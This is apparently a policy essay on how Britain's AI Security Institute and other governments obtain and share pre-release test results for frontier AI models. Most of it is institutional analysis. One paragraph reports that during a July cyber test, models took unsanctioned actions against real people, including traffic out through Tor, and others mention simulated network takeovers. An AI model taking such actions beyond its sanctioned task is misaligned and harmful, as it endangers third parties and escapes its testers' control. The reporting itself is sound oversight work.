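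**Agreements with testing institutes** avoid that duplication and seem to be the best value. AISI already gets early access to many models and employs people who can test them. The Bank of England could sign a standing agreement with AISI, which would tell named officials about any finding that affects banks, ideally within a day or two. AISI would also run a few tests the Bank chooses. The Fed could make the same arrangement with CAISI. Developers would have to allow the institutes to pass on what they learned.

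In return, the Bank can offer AISI what it has learned about how banks' defences fail. Since 2014, its CBEST scheme has had security professionals attack financial firms' live systems in controlled tests, using methods that criminals or spies might use. AISI could use this knowledge to build a realistic simulated bank, and testers could then have a frontier model attack the simulation rather than a working payment system. If the model got in, the Bank could tell lenders which defence to fix first, including lenders that had never been offered the model.

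## Sharing information between governments

An agreement between AISI and the Bank of England would be of little use if AISI couldn't get access to the newest models. This became a real possibility in September 2026, when the White House asked two American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had tested them.

A government with no leading developer of its own can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees and the developer's home government, usually that of the United States, allows it. Even Britain is in this position, because Google DeepMind, though based in London, belongs to an American company.

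Dependence can also make governments reluctant to ask for much. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that middle powers are somewhat less willing to impose strict rules because they worry about their access to frontier technology. It adds that many developing countries care more about getting AI infrastructure and computing power than about regulating AI independently. It also points out that most regulators can't compel developers to disclose test results, so they rely on what companies volunteer. The EU's AI Office is an exception, but its powers work because developers want to sell to 450 million people. If a small country made the same demands, developers might stop selling there.

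### Washington asks to go first

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Eight days later, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had not let the UK's AISI test the model before release, although similar American organisations had access. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier AI.

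On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan.

The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models, Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported. A senior official told Politico that the US should go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Outsiders can't check the claim about past policy because nobody publishes when each government receives each model.

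The British government argued that it needed to understand the risks for itself. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament that the country couldn't rely solely on the companies to assess their own technology (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

The American security argument has some force. A model that can find unknown flaws in government software gives anyone who has it a head start, and even close allies have spies. But British agencies run much of the same software, so they have the same reason to look for flaws early. The US could also have tested first without shutting AISI out. If a US review takes the full 30 days that the June executive order allows, and the developer releases the model the next day, AISI gets no time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, so it could have had the last four of the 30, or worked alongside the Americans.

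### Did Anthropic comply?

Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request. In its announcement, the company described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to work with the government on giving access to more partners, including foreign ones. This is consistent with Anthropic having agreed, but Mythos 5.1 came out more than three weeks before Politico's story, and the date of the request does not seem to be public. The White House may have asked in August, or Anthropic may have held the model back on its own initiative after losing two products to export controls in June.

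A third possibility is that Anthropic was worried about AISI's security, since Mythos 5 had acted against real people during an AISI test in July. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not explained AISI's exclusion or linked it to that test. The White House request is the most likely explanation because it's the only one officials have vouched for.

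OpenAI's response is harder to judge. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and the results, reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026), were public by 29 September, five days after Politico's story. AISI probably had the model before the White House made its request, so this doesn't show that OpenAI refused the request. On 22 September, Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly counted Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had withheld from AISI that month.

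### AISI's access since October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind after lobbying by Narayan. AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The next day, the British government said that AISI would keep testing models before release, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Trump's representatives and the two companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), so the early evidence for the reversal came from the British side.

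OpenAI's conduct supports it. According to Constantin, the company let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before its release, though US officials may well have tested it first. AISI's test is the only confirmed pre-release test in the eight weeks after the reversal. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and neither the company nor AISI seems to have said publicly whether AISI tested the model beforehand.

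Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution seems right. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, called AISI's access a system of patronage that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspected, of the US government. No published rule would stop the White House from making the same request again. According to Conner, the unpublished US framework leaves open whether developers may share models with foreign governments. Britain could ask for a written rule that lets the US test first but gives AISI at least a week to test before release.

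### What testing institutes share with each other

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum in April 2024 under which their AI safety institutes would share information about models' capabilities and risks, run at least one joint test on a publicly available model, and consider lending each other staff. That autumn the institutes went further and jointly tested two unreleased models. But the memorandum covers only cooperation between the institutes and gives AISI no right to access a company's model.

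A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. Members have run several joint tests:

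- In 2024, they tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, on general knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it made things up when answering from a document. Small differences in how each team set up the test changed the scores.
- They then tested two more open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English.
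- In 2025, they tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive data, fraud and cyberattacks.

The network mainly shares methods. Kenya, for example, gets experience with testing and a test in one of its own languages that no developer is likely to provide. But the first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so they gave members no advance information about upcoming models.

Shared methods become more useful when one member has access that the others lack. If AISI reports that a new model can take over a company's network, Australian officials can judge the claim much better if they have run similar tests themselves and know which testing choices affect the score. Chatham House argues that countries can't reach international agreements without some shared assessment of the risks, and joint tests are a modest start toward one.

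### The Five Eyes warning

Intelligence agencies can share more sensitive findings. In late June 2026, the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a rare joint warning that frontier AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. They told boards and executives to make sure their defences would hold up in a real incident, and to use AI for defence as well as efficiency.

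The warning was easy to share and could reach anyone who read the news. Five months later, AISI found that two OpenAI models could take over a well-defended simulated network, so the timing now looks about right, though taking over a simulated network isn't the same as crippling a government. But the quoted advice is very general. A hospital's managers could learn from it that they should worry, but not which systems to fix first.

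A standard reason such warnings contain so little evidence is a long-standing rule among intelligence services that an agency can't pass on secret information without the consent of the agency that supplied it. If the NSA told its British counterpart how a model had broken into a certain kind of network, Britain couldn't tell Germany without the NSA's consent. This rule makes the NSA more willing to share with Britain, but countries outside the alliance mostly get the conclusions without the evidence.

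Even the members didn't have equal access. About two weeks before the warning, the Commerce Department had blocked foreign nationals, including those of the other four countries, from using Mythos 5. Those countries' intelligence agencies may have had private arrangements, but their banks and power companies received a warning about a kind of model they couldn't use to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

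### How closely does Europe follow frontier AI?

The EU has more legal power over developers than any of these arrangements provide, but it may lack the staff to use what it learns. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) found that continental Europe had limited "strategic awareness" of frontier AI. By this they mean the ability to track what models can do, work out what that means for society and national security, and compare its position with that of its rivals. The research institute RAND Europe published the study in December 2025, and its authors reissued it in May 2026.

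They use Britain as the benchmark. By an estimate from a government source, at least 300 full-time staff at AISI and its parent department work on AI policy and strategic awareness. AISI also has a team that tracks warning signs and writes briefings for decision-makers. The rest of Europe has less:

- **The EU's AI Office** began with a budget of €46 million, against about €113 million for AISI. Per inhabitant, Britain's starting budget was roughly 16 times as large. The office's pay and hiring rules are less flexible than AISI's, and it can't work on defence or national security, which remain the job of national governments.
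- **France** has an institute called INESIA, which is a consortium of existing bodies. It can work on national security, but critics say it lacks a stable budget and that its members may compete with each other.
- **Germany** has no testing institute. Its experts are spread across the chancellery, at least five ministries and the federal information security office. It doesn't take part in the international network itself, though the EU does.

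The limit on the AI Office's mandate may be the most serious of these weaknesses. If the office learned that a model could attack power grids, it would have to rely on national governments to respond, and many of them have no obvious contact for such a warning.

The study is better evidence about institutions than about what officials know. It reviewed around 300 documents but didn't test officials' knowledge. Its core review covered only publications in English, so it could have missed work inside French and German ministries, but those omissions wouldn't change the budgets or the AI Office's mandate.

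Negele and colleagues propose that the president of the European Commission order a report on how Europe should prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. The report would cover how Europe can benefit without losing its sovereignty, how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can help keep the world stable. Their model is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which took about a year. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that the best models can complete grows about sevenfold in that time. A report might still be worthwhile because it could get 27 governments to take the subject seriously, but it shouldn't delay hiring.

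The paper argues that hiring is mostly a matter of political will, since many of the best-qualified German AI scientists already work in Silicon Valley or at foreign testing institutes. It also suggests that Britain's expertise helped it get wide access to American models. That is plausible, but Britain lost some of that access in September 2026 even though it still had the same expertise.

### What a country can learn without permission

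After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing for two days. Other countries learned of the accident because workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. A dangerous model inside a company gives off no such signal, but a government can learn a good deal about released models without asking anyone.

| Source | What a government can learn | Where it stops |
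|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Almost anything it can test, with safeguards removed | Months behind the best closed models |
| Paid access to closed models | What an ordinary customer can do | Safeguards block many dangerous requests |
| Developers' reports | The developer's own tests and judgements | Redactions and little on unreleased models |
| Published AISI and METR results | An outside check on some of those judgements | Models they couldn't test, findings they couldn't publish |

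Open-weight models have become a better guide to the frontier. According to the AI Security Institute, they now lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If developers typically use a model internally for six weeks before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, open-weight models are roughly five and a half to eight and a half months behind what the leading developer already has.

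The gap between open-weight and closed models could widen again. Axios notes that Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of training their models on millions of exchanges with Claude. If some of the progress in open-weight models comes from copying closed ones, American companies could slow it by stopping the copying. They would have good commercial and security reasons to do so, but foreign governments that rely on open-weight models to understand the frontier would then have more outdated information.

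The September dispute shows how much a government can learn from published documents. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1, which it released for general use, is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. AISI could presumably have paid for Fable like any other customer, but the safeguards would have blocked much of its cyber and biology testing. Anthropic published its own conclusions on both subjects in its report on the two models. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

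Any ministry could read this on the day of release, but it couldn't get AISI's opinion of whether Anthropic was right. METR's tests did support the company's low estimate of the risk from automated AI research.

Published documents are least useful for learning about models that a company has not yet released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers some unreleased models, but its headings refer to one only as "Model 2". A foreign official can learn that such a model exists and roughly how worried the company is, but has to wait for more information.

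Some companies offer a way around American restrictions. Japan's Sakana AI sells a system called Fugu Ultra that switches between publicly available models, and advertises it as frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Switching may protect a customer if one model becomes unavailable, but it wouldn't help much if the US government restricted several at once. It also gives governments no information about models that aren't yet public.

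### Would wider sharing cause leaks?

The main objection to sharing with more governments is the risk of theft, which grows with every agency that has access. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies couldn't stop a hostile country from stealing their models. This is a good reason not to send copies of the weights to several governments. But testers can usually run a model on the developer's servers, so the weights needn't leave the company. Thieves could still steal records of successful attacks, or a tester's login, which might let them use a model without its safeguards.

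AISI's July incident shows that these worries are realistic. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that on 28 July, AISI's security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic goes. AISI then reviewed 122 runs of one cyber challenge and found 10 in which a model had taken unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and it accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It found no evidence of real-world harm. No spy was involved, but a less experienced institute might not have noticed the traffic.

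Tiered access would solve much of the problem of sharing information between governments. A few institutes with secure facilities would test unreleased models with the safeguards off. Allied security agencies would get the detailed results, including how a model broke into a system. Every other government would get the conclusion and advice on what to do. An official in Nairobi could act on AISI's latest cyber results without running the models, if the advice explained which defences had failed.

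Sharing results is also safer than sharing models because someone who steals a summary learns that an attack is possible, but not how to carry it out. But governments in the lower tiers have to trust the testers, and the country that controls the models decides which tier each government belongs in. Each step also takes time. If a finding spent a month at each of two steps, the length of tasks the best models can complete would grow by a factor of about 1.4 before the finding arrived. The institutes could avoid most of that delay by writing the short version first and sending it out within days.

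### What countries without developers can bargain for

A small country has little to offer a developer on its own, but several could pool their staff in one institute and make a joint request. They could offer tests in languages that the developer's staff don't speak, or knowledge of how attackers operate in their region.

Countries that buy a lot of AI, or that agree to host data centres, have more to bargain with. They could use their contracts to secure a right to early test results. Britain's technology deal with the United States brought promises of £31 billion in AI infrastructure investment, according to Negele and colleagues. A government negotiating the next such deal could ask for a guaranteed testing period as well as money. It might have to accept less investment, and the US government could still overrule the company.

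Britain will also hold the G20 presidency next year, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use it to seek common safety standards. Agreement looks unlikely while Trump argues that American developers should largely police themselves. Chatham House thinks durable international rules may come only after a crisis, as they did for nuclear accidents. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention requiring early notification of such accidents.

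A similar rule for AI incidents would be a much smaller request than access to unreleased models, and might be adopted before a disaster. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. The United States could agree to share any report that concerns another country's networks, with the model's details removed, and ask for the same in return.
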